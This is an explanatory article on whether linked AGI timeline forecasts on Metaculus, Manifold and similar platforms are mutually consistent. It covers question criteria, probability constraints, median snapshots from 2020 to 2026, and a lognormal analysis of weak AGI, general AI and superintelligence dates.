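# Consistency among linked AGI forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold and other prediction platforms

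## What are the linked AGI questions, and what would make their forecasts consistent?

Forecasting platforms are websites where people put probabilities on future events and later see how well they did. Several host questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can. These questions cover when AI will pass particular tests, when AGI will arrive, how soon a far more capable system will follow, and what will happen to the economy afterwards.

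The answers to linked AGI questions constrain one another. Giving 60% to AGI before 2030 and 50% to AGI before 2032 is inconsistent, because if AGI arrives before 2030, it also arrives before 2032. Forecasts are consistent, or coherent, if a single probability distribution over all the outcomes could produce them. Incoherence shows that at least one forecast is wrong, although coherent forecasts can be badly wrong too. Anyone can check for incoherence by hand long before the questions close, which is useful for AGI because some of the questions close in the 22nd century.

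### The platforms

Many of the AGI dates in circulation come from Metaculus, which its *FAQ* describes as an aggregator, not a prediction market. Users state probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Users earn scores and, in some tournaments, cash prizes.

On Manifold, users trade shares in outcomes with play money, as the sign-up offer on Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* shows, and the price of a share serves as the probability. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and The Atlantic's *The Prediction Singularity Is Upon Us* reports that large sums are traded on them every month. On all three markets, inconsistent prices can create an arbitrage, a set of trades that cannot lose whatever happens. A Metaculus user who spots the same inconsistency can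 only change their own forecast.

### The four Metaculus questions

Two of the central questions ask for a date and two ask for a number of months.

The weak AGI question is the oldest. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened it on 18 January 2020. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post comparing the AGI questions, reproduces the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question ends. One AI system must be able to:

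- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a typed conversation in which judges cannot tell the program from a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose sentences contain ambiguous pronouns that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT (the American college entrance exam) from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
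- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The general AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020 with a harder list. Its system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
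- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on the question set of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.

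The MMLU condition used to be stricter. The older wording in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* required at least 75% on every subject as well as a 90% average. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, dated 26 February 2026, has only the 90% average. Forecasts made before and after that change therefore concern slightly different events, although the page looks like one continuous question.

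Both questions require a single "unified" system. The general AI question's explanation, which Andy Matuschak quotes in his published notes, says the system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task or report its progress while building the model car. The weak AGI question has a parallel clause about SAT problems and videogame play. This requirement rules out four specialist programs behind a common front end, but it does not clearly exclude one neural network trained on exactly the four tests in a question, so either question could resolve positively for a system less general than the word "general" suggests.

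The gap question, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), asks for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. A user named casens opened it on 30 December 2021. Metaculus defines a superintelligent AI as one that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in the field. The tasks include top-level play in e-sports and physical sports, cooking, psychotherapy, original art, Nobel-worthy science, and professional software and AI design. The AI may do these tasks itself or design sub-agents to do them, and different sub-agents may do different tasks. It doesn't need to have every skill already, as long as it can learn or invent the ability to do any given task in less than seven days, with ordinary access to the internet and computing power. Widespread media and historical consensus determines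 when this has happened.

The end of the gap has a demanding definition, but the start is less certain. The title puts "weak" in brackets, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* leaves open which definition of weak AGI the question uses. The natural reading is the four-part test from the weak AGI question, but a forecaster might have a broader idea of human-level AI in mind and measure the gap from a different date. A smaller mismatch is that the weak AGI question requires a system to be tested and publicly announced, while the gap question's title refers to creation. If a laboratory kept a qualifying system secret for six months, weak AGI would arrive six months later under the first question than under the second.

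Matthew Barnett wrote the oracle question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which opened on 5 May 2020 and asks how long the first superintelligent oracle will take to follow. The literature on superintelligence uses "oracle" for a system that only answers questions and does not otherwise act in the world. This question also counts from the creation of weak AGI, written here without the brackets. Its answer scale runs up to 360 months, compared with 600 on the gap question.

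### How to read a date forecast

A forecast of when an event will happen is a probability distribution over dates. The cumulative distribution gives, for every date t, the probability that the event has happened by t, so it never falls as t moves later.

In a snapshot from some time after 15 May 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the general AI question gave a 25% probability of arrival by 26 March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030 (the median) and 75% by October 2036. The forecast was lopsided, with the second quarter of the probability covering about two years and seven months, the third nearly six years, and the last everything after October 2036, including the possibility that no such system ever appears. The cumulative probability need not reach 100% within the question's date range. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast for general AI placed 1.7% of the probability beyond December 2199.

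The headline date is only the median, and it moves quickly. It was April 2033 on 26 February 2026, but by 15 March it had moved seven months earlier, to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Comparing one question's forecast from February with another's from March can therefore create a contradiction that did not exist on any single day.

### Order

Suppose that event B cannot happen before event A. Then, for every date t,

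P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t).

The curve for B never rises above the curve for A, and each quartile of B falls on or after the same quartile of A. The simplest AGI example is one event with two deadlines, where "AGI before 2030" cannot be more likely than "AGI before 2031". This constraint is strict, meaning that a violation contradicts the questions' wording. It holds for any definition of AGI, as long as both questions use the same one.

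Other orderings are plausible but not logically necessary, so forecasts that violate them imply an unlikely course of events rather than a contradiction. For example, an AI that matches the best humans at every task can presumably also answer questions as well as they can, so the first superintelligent oracle should arrive no later than the first superintelligent AI. The medians in late October 2025 fit this order, at 22.4 months after weak AGI for the oracle (on the page by casens) and 32.8 months for superintelligent AI (on the page by Anthony). The upper quartiles reversed it. Forecasters gave superintelligent AI a 75% chance of arriving within 135 months, but gave the oracle the same chance only within 159 months. Comparing only the medians would have missed this reversal. It may not be a real inconsistency, because the order need not hold if forecasters took "superintelligent oracle"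 to mean something well beyond the best human experts.

In the pair that readers compare most often, weak AGI would also plausibly come before general AI, but it does not have to. The general AI criteria are harder overall, but they omit three of the weak AGI conditions: Montezuma's Revenge, the Winograd test and the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data. A system could build the model Ferrari, withstand two hours of hostile questioning and pass both benchmarks without ever having played an Atari game. The SAT limit is the most awkward of the missing conditions, because developers train large models on huge collections of text that probably include many old exam papers. A very capable system could fail the weak AGI test for that reason and still pass the general AI one.

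How much room does this leave? A system that passes the general test could probably learn the game soon afterwards, or its developers could train a sister model with the exam papers removed, if anyone cared to try. So most forecasters would still expect the weak milestone first. The constraint can allow for the exception explicitly. If e is the probability that general AI comes first, then

P(general AI by t) ≤ P(weak AGI by t) + e.

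If general AI arrives by t, either weak AGI has also arrived by t or general AI came first. A forecaster who puts e, the probability that general AI comes first, at 5% can therefore have a general AI curve up to five percentage points above the weak AGI curve, but a larger gap would be inconsistent. Assuming that general AI can't arrive before weak AGI means setting e to zero.

General AI and superintelligence come closer to having a fixed order, with general AI arriving first or at the same time. The general AI criteria are "all completable by at least some humans", according to the question text, and Metaculus defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do any human task, so it should be able to pass the general AI test. The superintelligence question could still resolve first because of two differences in the criteria. A superintelligent AI may delegate to separate sub-agents, whereas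 general AI has to be one unified system. General AI also needs a test and a public announcement, while superintelligence needs only a consensus that it exists. Neither difference seems likely to separate the two dates by years.

Similar comparisons exist across platforms and surveys. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, rates the tournament's criteria for advanced AI as stronger than those of Metaculus' weak AGI question. It also distinguishes human-level machine intelligence, which has to outperform people at all tasks, from transformative AI, which could complement people at some of them. Such rankings give a sensible expected order, but they are judgements about difficulty. Passing the harder test does not guarantee passing the easier one if the harder test omits even one of the easier test's conditions.

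### Sums of dates and gaps

If superintelligence follows weak AGI after a gap, then

date of superintelligence = date of weak AGI + gap.

For example, if weak AGI arrives in September 2027 and the gap is 24 months, superintelligence arrives in September 2029. The equation holds exactly when all three quantities use the same definitions, but the gap question's starting point is unclear. If the gap is measured from a later, more impressive system, adding it to the weak AGI date gives a superintelligence date that is too early.

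The gap can be close to zero. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, a market on a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence, explicitly allows for the first AGI also being the first superintelligence. In July 2025, the Metaculus forecast on the gap question put 1.2% of the probability below 0.033 months (about one day) and 12.1% above 600 months (fifty years). The scale for that question doesn't include negative gaps. But Metaculus also asks, in a question listed beside the oracle question, how many years before or after AGI the world's output will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. The sum works there too, with a negative gap if the economic jump comes first.

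The equation holds in every possible future, but it does not hold for medians. A reply to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* makes this point, and a small invented example shows why. One forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI | Gap | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2027 | 6 years | 2033 |
| Second | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |
| Third | 2033 | 2 years | 2035 |

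The median date of weak AGI is 2029 and the median gap is two years, which add up to 2031, but the median date of superintelligence is 2033. The forecaster is still coherent, because medians need not add up the way means do. In this example, the mean gap is three years, and the mean date of superintelligence is three years after the mean date of weak AGI. However, Metaculus publishes medians, and with 12.1% of the probability beyond fifty years, a mean would depend heavily on how far out one placed that tail.

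Published quartiles still support a strict test. Let a be any date and b any length of time. Then

Forecasts for the date of weak AGI, the date of superintelligence, and the gap between them are consistent only if they satisfy these bounds for every date a and length of time b: P(weak AGI by a) + P(gap ≤ b) − 1 ≤ P(superintelligence by a + b) ≤ P(weak AGI by a) + P(gap ≤ b).

The left side holds because if weak AGI arrives by a and the gap is at most b, superintelligence must arrive by a + b. The right side holds because if weak AGI arrives after a and the gap is longer than b, superintelligence must arrive after a + b.

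In the 2026 snapshot, Metaculus had quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 for weak AGI, and of 8.45 and 117 months for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. Adding the upper quartiles gives August 2039, so the probability of superintelligence by then had to be at least 50%. Adding the lower quartiles gives early June 2027, so the probability by then could be at most 50%. A coherent median for superintelligence could therefore lie anywhere between June 2027 and August 2039, and only a median outside that twelve-year window would have proved the forecasts inconsistent. Narrowing the window requires an assumption about how the date of weak AGI and the length of the gap are related, such as whether an early AGI makes a short gap more likely.

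### Tests with several parts

A test with several parts is passed no earlier than its last part. In probabilities,

P(whole test by t) ≤ the smallest of P(part 1 by t), P(part 2 by t), and so on.

A forecaster who gives a 35% chance that a robot will assemble the model Ferrari by 2030 can give general AI at most a 35% chance by 2030, however confident they are about the other three criteria.

Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives the probability that AI has passed all of them only if the parts are independent. Four independent parts at 80% each would give 41%, but progress in AI tends to help with several tests at once. If the four successes always came together, the probability that AI had passed every part would be 80%. If the failures never overlapped, it would be 20%. Any value in between is also coherent. A forecast for the whole test can be below 20% and still be coherent,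 because the whole test requires a single unified system to pass all four parts, and different systems might pass them separately.

The forecast for a part is a strict ceiling on the forecast for the whole when both questions word the shared condition the same way, but often they don't. The general AI question allows a demonstration "sufficiently similar" to building the Ferrari. A separate question that required the exact kit could still be open when the general AI question resolved, so a lower forecast on it would not be a ceiling on the general AI forecast.

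### Conditional forecasts

The last constraint links a forecast with its "if" versions. By the law of total probability,

P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × P(not A).

In a consistent set of forecasts, the overall chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is an average of the chance if AGI arrives early and the chance if it does not, weighted by how likely an early arrival is. It must therefore lie between those two chances. Metaculus publishes such forecasts as conditional pairs, which link two existing yes/no questions. Forecasters estimate the probability of the second outcome under each answer to the first question. Together with the forecasts on the two original questions, this gives four numbers, and any three generally determine the fourth.

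The same law applies to more than two cases. In October 2025, the forecasts of existential risk from AGI on a question listed on the page by casens were 53% if AGI arrived between October 2022 and the end of 2024, 40% if it arrived in 2025–2029, and 29% if it arrived in 2030–2039. A forecaster who accepted these figures and gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the second period and a 60% chance of arriving in the third would need an overall risk of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 29%, or 33.4%. The 53% has zero weight for anyone who thinks AGI did not arrive by the end of 2024.

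The probabilities of a set of cases must add up to 100% if the cases don't overlap and together cover every outcome. Manifold's fast take-off market offered both "Before 2030" and "After 2030 / Never", which cannot both come true. They stood at 42% and 76% in March 2025, a total of 118%, and at 20% and 84% in February 2026, a total of 104%. Read literally, the two labels leave out the year 2030 itself, so a coherent total could be below 100% but not above it.

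The law of total probability always holds, but it is only reliable as a check on published forecasts to the extent that their questions refer to the same events. If the people who answered the question about existential risk had a more powerful "AGI" in mind than the one in the general AI question, the arrival dates forecast for the general AI question are the wrong weights for the risk forecasts. A mismatch in the total would then first suggest a difference in definitions, not necessarily a mistake about risk.

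## Does Metaculus date weak AGI before general AI?

In every snapshot with both forecasts, from 2022 to July 2026, the Metaculus community expected the first weakly general AI system to arrive years before the first general one. The gap between the two medians has shrunk from almost fifteen years to just over three.

The table gives each median, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets where known. The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted in July 2023. Its two readings for 2022 date from about a year earlier and may be from different days.

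| Date | Weak AGI | Forecasters | General AI | Forecasters | Distance between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 | not yet open | – | – |
| 2022 | Oct 2042 | – | mid-2057 | – | almost 15 years |
| 2023 | Jan 2026 | 747 | Oct 2031 | – | 69 months |
| Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 (10 Sep 2025 – 5 Oct 2029) | 1,554 | 1 Jan 2032 (26 Jul 2027 – 9 Apr 2043) | 1,437 | 61 months |
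| 22 Feb 2025 | – | – | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 – 18 Apr 2038) | 1,499 | – |
| Aug 2025 (weak 31st, general 9th) | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030) | 1,674 | Jul 2032 (28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | 1,741 | 63 months |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 1.7k | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | 1.8k | 68 months |
| Jan 2026 | – | – | Nov 2033 | – | – |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | 1.7k | Aug 2032 | 1.8k | 52 months |
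| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | 1.7k | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | 1.9k | 56 months |
| Jul 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029) | 1.8k | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | 1.9k | 38 months |

The figures in the last row appear in copies of Metaculus from both 26 July and 26 October 2026, with no change for either question. Thousands of people can revise these forecasts at any time, so the predicted dates are unlikely to have stayed the same to the day for three months. The October copy probably contains old data, which makes July the safer date for the row. The weak AGI figures for December 2024 have the same problem, because a copy from 28 January 2025 repeats them unchanged.

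### The order at all three quartiles

Four of the snapshots have quartiles for both questions, and the forecast date for general AI is later in all twelve comparisons. The next table gives the gaps in months.

| Snapshot | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 23 | 61 | 162 |
| August 2025 | 23 | 63 | 138 |
| June 2026 | 28 | 56 | 111 |
| July 2026 | 18 | 38 | 83 |

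The quartiles also determine which forecast was higher on most of the dates between them. In the July 2026 snapshot, the cumulative probability of weak AGI reached 25% on 23 September 2026, while that of general AI did not reach 25% until 26 March 2028. By then weak AGI had passed 50%, which general AI did not reach until 8 November 2030. By that date weak AGI had passed 75%, which general AI did not reach until October 2036. The weak AGI curve therefore could not fall below the general AI curve on any day from late September 2026 to October 2036, whatever its shape between the published points. The same argument works for the other three snapshots, with different dates. A reversal is possible only in the tails, where both probabilities are below 25% or both are above 75%.

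A small reversal of the expected order did appear in the far tail of the forecasts in summer 2025. On 9 August, Metaculus gave general AI a 1.4% chance of arriving after 2199. On 31 August, it gave weak AGI a 2.3% chance of arriving after the start of 2200, up from 1.5% on 18 July. Taken at face value, general AI was about 0.9 percentage points more likely than weak AGI to arrive by 2200. The tails had been in the expected order in December 2024, at 1.0% for weak AGI and 2.7% for general AI.

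This reversal is too small to count as evidence of a contradiction. A forecaster who gives general AI a 1% chance of coming first could hold both views. The difference is also close to the size of the noise. In December 2024, the weak AGI forecast still had 0.4% of its probability before 27 March 2020, although no such system had existed then. According to Metaculus's FAQ, users build a date forecast from up to five logistic curves, which are bell-shaped with long tails. A wide curve can put a little probability beyond both ends of the scale without the forecaster intending it.

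### Do the two forecasts move together?

The Metaculus medians for weak AGI and general AI usually move in the same direction, but by different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 readings, the weak AGI median moved earlier by nearly seventeen years and the general AI median by about twenty-six. The Decoder reported that advances in language models were the probable cause of both shifts.

Both medians are available at the start and end of five intervals from December 2024 to July 2026. Both moved later in three intervals and earlier in one. In the fifth, from October 2025 to March 2026, the weak AGI median moved six months later and the general AI median moved ten months earlier.

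In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tries to trace the swings to particular news. He starts with o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In late 2024 and early 2025, these models led many people to forecast AGI sooner. The Metaculus median for general AI was January 2032 in December 2024. It fell to around mid-2030 on 4 February 2025, the date of a post excerpted by Longterm Wiki, and to April 2030 on 22 February, as Metaculus shows.

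According to Wiblin, two discoveries then led forecasters to expect later dates. Training on mathematics and coding had not made the models much better at everyday jobs such as booking a flight, and more than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which the world's supply of chips could not support indefinitely. By August, the median forecast for general AI had returned to July 2032, and in January 2026 it reached November 2033.

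The weak AGI median was December 2026 before this dip. After it, the Metaculus page of 18 July 2025 showed a median of May 2027. The two readings are too far apart in time to show whether the weak AGI median also moved to a much earlier date in February and then recovered.

Opinion changed direction again in December 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that programmers found could finish substantial coding projects on its own. The general AI median then moved earlier, from November 2033 in January to August 2032 on 20 March. The weak AGI median moved later over the winter, which looks odd because weak AGI is the easier test and forecasters had the same news.

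Part of the explanation is that the weak AGI date receded by about a month for every month that passed between December 2024 and June 2026. The median was 24 months away in December 2024 and October 2025, 25 months away in March 2026, and 24 months away again in June 2026. Forecasters may have thought that the remaining obstacle was someone putting a single system through all four tests, in which case a better coding agent would not have shortened the wait much. Many of them may also have pushed the date back because it had come too close.

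The wait finally shortened in the summer. Between the June and July snapshots, the weak AGI median moved ten months earlier and the general AI median 27 months earlier. The weak AGI question gained 65 comments between those two copies, compared with 25 in the three months before, so people were probably revisiting it in numbers. Wiblin's second account, recorded on 3 July, lists several developments that could have moved both forecasts:

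- AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its own research.
- The company's Mythos model had arrived about three months ahead of the trend in capabilities.
- Longer thinking time had turned out to be less expensive than Wiblin believed in January.

Wiblin's own AGI dates had moved earlier by about a year since the start of 2026. The timing fits the fall on Metaculus, but is not enough to tell which of these developments, if any, caused the fall.

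The forecast date for general AI fell by 27 months and the date for weak AGI by ten, but weak AGI moved slightly more in proportion to the time remaining. Measured from the day of each snapshot, the wait for weak AGI fell from 24 months to 13, and the wait for general AI from 80 months to 51. General AI has been roughly three to four times as far away as weak AGI in every paired snapshot since 2023. When both waits shrink by a similar proportion, the gap between the dates shrinks too, so it could have narrowed from 56 months to 38 without forecasters deciding that the two tests are now closer in difficulty.

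### The shorter range of the general AI question

A change to the general AI question could also have moved its median earlier without any news. On 9 August 2025, the question still closed on 24 December 2199. In Longterm Wiki's copy from 26 February 2026, the scale ended in 2079.

The weak AGI question kept its long range. A Longterm Wiki copy of 20 March 2026 shows both questions' scales. The weak AGI scale runs to 2200, with marks a year or less apart in the early 2020s and 59 years apart at the end. The general AI scale seems to be evenly spaced, since the question's history chart in the 15 March copy has marks about six years apart throughout.

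A Metaculus scale can have an open or a closed end. If the end is open, forecasters can still put probability on dates beyond it, so shortening the scale need not change the median. For example, the median is the same whether the latest 10% of the probability is spread over the 22nd century or grouped as "after 2079".

With a closed end, all the probability has to fit inside the range. Suppose a share q lay beyond 2079 and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion to fill the space. For every date t up to the limit,

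new P(general AI by t) = old P(general AI by t) ÷ (1 − q).

The new median is then the date at which the old probability was 50% × (1 − q). If q is 10%, the new median is the old 45% point and the new upper quartile is the old 67.5% point. For the forecast of 9 August 2025, with straight lines drawn between its quartiles, this would move the median from July 2032 to about August 2031 and the upper quartile from December 2041 to about February 2039. The 10% is only an illustration. Based on the published figures, the real share is somewhere between 1.4% (the probability after 2199) and 25% (the probability after December 2041).

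The general AI scale had an open end before the change. If Metaculus kept it open, the change didn't force the median to move, but it could still have affected the median indirectly. A guide to Metaculus' data interface on skills.sh describes a date forecast as 201 cumulative probabilities at points along the question's range. To keep old forecasts after shortening the range, Metaculus would have to recalculate those probabilities for a new set of dates, and an approximate conversion could shift the quartiles a little.

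Forecasters also have less reason to think carefully about very late dates when those dates fall outside the question's range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site collects only a total probability for outcomes outside the range and scores them like a yes/no question. A forecaster therefore can't improve their score by distinguishing 2090 from 2190 if both are past the range.

Squeezing the late tail into a shorter range would shift the upper quartile earlier by the most and the lower quartile by the least. The forecasts changed in roughly that pattern between August 2025 and June 2026. General AI's lower quartile moved 16 months later and its median seven months later, but its upper quartile moved six months earlier. Weak AGI's range had not changed, and its lower quartile, median and upper quartile moved later by 10, 14 and 21 months.

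Given this comparison, the range plausibly had some effect, but there are other explanations. Forecasters may have become more confident that general AI would arrive by the early 2040s. Metaculus also relaxed the MMLU condition during roughly the same period, since the post of 4 February 2025 still lists the stricter version. That change should make the forecast date earlier, though many forecasters probably considered the robot and the two-hour Turing test harder obstacles.

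Both changes would tend to move the general AI date closer to the weak AGI date, so neither can explain why weak AGI comes first. They may have exaggerated the narrowing of the gap from 68 months in October 2025 to 52 in March 2026. Both were already in place when the general AI median fell by seven months between 26 February and 15 March, and when it fell by much more that summer, so they explain neither fall well.

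## Does Metaculus date superintelligence before general AI?

None of the four Metaculus questions covers the date of superintelligence, so readers estimate it by adding the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence to the median date of weak AGI. In October 2025, this sum was 35 months earlier than the median date of general AI, and in July 2026 it was ten months earlier. This order looks wrong, since a superintelligent AI should be able to do everything the general AI test requires. But the sum of two medians need not equal the median of the sum, and the size of the problem depends on whether a short gap tends to follow an early AGI.

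### How readers noticed

Metaculus forecasts at one point put general AI in 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, but put superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. When a reader asked what they were missing, someone replied that the inconsistency was real and had persisted even though people had pointed it out at least twice before.

This exchange probably took place in the winter of 2022–23. On 31 October 2022, the medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. The post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, which had comments by March 2023, implies dates of about 2025 and 2033.

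Another participant in the exchange saw no point in reconciling the numbers, because nobody had shown that crowds could forecast a new technology so far ahead. Vasco Grilo's comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* gives Brier scores for the Metaculus community. A Brier score averages the squared error of probability forecasts, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The community scored 0.145 one year before questions resolved (334 questions) and 0.133 three years before (57 questions). Five years before, it scored 0.278, but on only eight questions. The record is therefore respectable up to three years ahead, but it includes very few questions at longer ranges, where most of the probability for superintelligence lies.

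The best-known version of the puzzle is the post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* Its medians suggest that it was written between summer 2023 and early 2025. The median forecast was 14 April 2026 for weak AGI and 26 January 2031 for general AI, about 57 months apart, but the median on the gap question was only 25.82 months. The poster believed that the gap question and the general AI question defined strong AI the same way, and wondered why the two intervals differed.

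The definitions differ, which makes the forecasts harder to reconcile. Superintelligence is the more demanding milestone, so the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence should be at least as long as the gap between weak AGI and general AI. A forecast well above 57 months for the gap to superintelligence would have been unremarkable.

People who replied offered four explanations:

- There might be arbitrage opportunities that too few traders had bothered to exploit. This can't be right as stated, because Metaculus has no trading.
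- Different people, with different ideas about AI, might be answering each question.
- Forecasters might forget to update some of their forecasts.
- The medians might simply fail to add up, even among forecasters who are each consistent.

Some evidence supports the third explanation. The gap question had 47 comments in November 2024, 49 in late October 2025 and 51 in July 2026. The weak AGI question gained 117 comments between October 2025 and July 2026. Few people seem to be thinking about the gap question when news moves the other forecasts, although 25 more forecasters joined it over those nine months.

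The fourth explanation is different in kind, because it would leave nothing to correct. It is also the only one that arithmetic can test.

### Adding the medians

The gap forecast was ten months at the time of the early exchange. By about mid-September 2024, Metaculus showed it at 48 months. That November, casens recorded it at 42.2 months, and in July 2025 at 29.9 months. It has stayed between 28 and 34 months in the snapshots since then.

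The next table adds each gap median to the weak AGI median. The October 2025 figures come from Anthony's page and the July 2026 figures from Metaculus. The summer 2025 row combines readings from 4 July, 18 July and 9 August, so it is less exact than the others.

| Snapshot | Weak AGI | Gap (months) | Weak AGI plus gap | General AI | Shortfall (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 2023–25 | 14 Apr 2026 | 25.8 | Jun 2028 | 26 Jan 2031 | 32 |
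| Summer 2025 | May 2027 | 29.9 | Nov 2029 | Jul 2032 | 32 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 32.8 | Jul 2030 | Jun 2033 | 35 |
| Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | about 34 | Feb 2031 | Aug 2032 | 18 |
| Jul 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 28.1 | Jan 2030 | 8 Nov 2030 | 10 |

The shortfall shrank by 25 months between October 2025 and July 2026 because the forecast date for general AI moved 30 months closer to the date for weak AGI. Forecasters also shortened the expected time from weak AGI to superintelligence by about five months, which partly offset that change.

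The shortfall may also have been small in late 2024. In September, Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was 13 April 2028, and adding the forecast gap of 48 months puts superintelligence in April 2032. The November figures, 2 October 2027 and 42.2 months, put it in April 2031, about nine months before the December median for general AI of 1 January 2032. That comparison is only a rough guide, because the weak AGI median moved almost ten months earlier between November and December. If it is roughly right, the shortfall widened in 2025, when the gap forecast fell but the time between the weak and general AI medians did not.

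### Testing the sum

Adding the medians is certain to give the correct median date for superintelligence only if the wait for weak AGI and the gap after it always rise and fall together. In that case, the future with the median AGI date also has the median gap. Otherwise the sum in the table can be wrong, and calculating the error requires the whole distribution of each wait.

Metaculus publishes three points of each distribution, which is enough for a rough fit. Count the wait for weak AGI in months from 1 July 2026, and assume that both waits are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Lognormal waits cannot be negative and have a long tail of late dates, as these forecasts do. The spread of the logarithm, σ, comes from the quartiles:

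σ = ln(upper quartile ÷ lower quartile) ÷ 1.349.

The 1.349 is the number of standard deviations between the quartiles of a bell curve.

| July 2026 forecast, in months | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for weak AGI | 2.8 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 1.98 |
| Gap from weak AGI to superintelligence | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 | 1.95 |

If the waits rise and fall together, the median total is 14.1 + 28.1 = 42.2 months, or January 2030.

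Now suppose instead that the waits are independent, so that learning the date of weak AGI would reveal nothing about the length of the gap. The probability that superintelligence arrives within s months is then

P(total ≤ s) = ∫ P(weak AGI within s − g months) × f(g) dg, for g from 0 to s,

where f is the probability density of the gap. Solving this numerically for a probability of 50% gives about 74 months, or late August 2032. Superintelligence now comes almost two years after general AI, and the contradiction is gone.

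The two answers are more than two and a half years apart, although they use the same published forecasts. They differ because one long wait is enough to make superintelligence late. The chance that both waits are shorter than their medians is 50% if they rise and fall together, but 25% if they are independent. Under independence, many futures combine an early AGI with a very long gap or a late AGI with a short one, and the probability of superintelligence by January 2030 is only about 36%.

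The independent calculation puts superintelligence later than general AI at the quartiles as well as the median. It gives superintelligence a probability of about 20% by 26 March 2028, when general AI reaches 25%; about 41% by 8 November 2030, when general AI reaches 50%; and at most 67% by October 2036, when general AI reaches 75%.

The fit is rough, and for weak AGI it makes late dates too likely, with an upper quartile of 54 months instead of the published 40. A curve with different spreads below and above the median can match all three published quartiles. With such curves for both waits, the independent calculation gives February 2032, six months earlier than before but still 15 months after the forecast date for general AI.

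### How closely are the two waits linked?

A realistic link between the two waits lies between these extremes. Its strength can be measured by the correlation between the logarithms of the waits, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). For the July 2026 forecasts, superintelligence and general AI have the same median date at a correlation of about 0.7, or slightly above 0.6 with the closer-fitting curves. At any higher correlation, superintelligence has the earlier median date.

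The October 2025 forecasts leave much less room. The weak AGI quartiles on the page by casens, from a few days before the other figures, were 9 April 2026 and May 2031. With those and the gap quartiles of 9.46 and 135 months, the lognormal calculation gives these results:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, waits perfectly linked | July 2030 | January 2030 |
| Superintelligence, waits independent | about January 2034 | about August 2032 |
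| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Correlation at which the medians coincide | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |

The arrival date of weak AGI and the length of the gap that follows are probably positively correlated. Faster chips, better algorithms and AI systems that help with AI research would bring weak AGI forward and then shorten the gap. A war over Taiwan, a shortage of electricity or strict regulation could delay weak AGI and lengthen the gap. Disagreement between forecasters also adds to the correlation, because someone who expects rapid progress will tend to give an early date and a short gap.

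However, weak AGI could also arrive late only because nobody has put a system through the four tests. The underlying technology would keep improving in the meantime, so superintelligence would follow sooner once a system finally passed. A longer wait for weak AGI would then go with a shorter gap between it and superintelligence, which would weaken the correlation or even reverse it.

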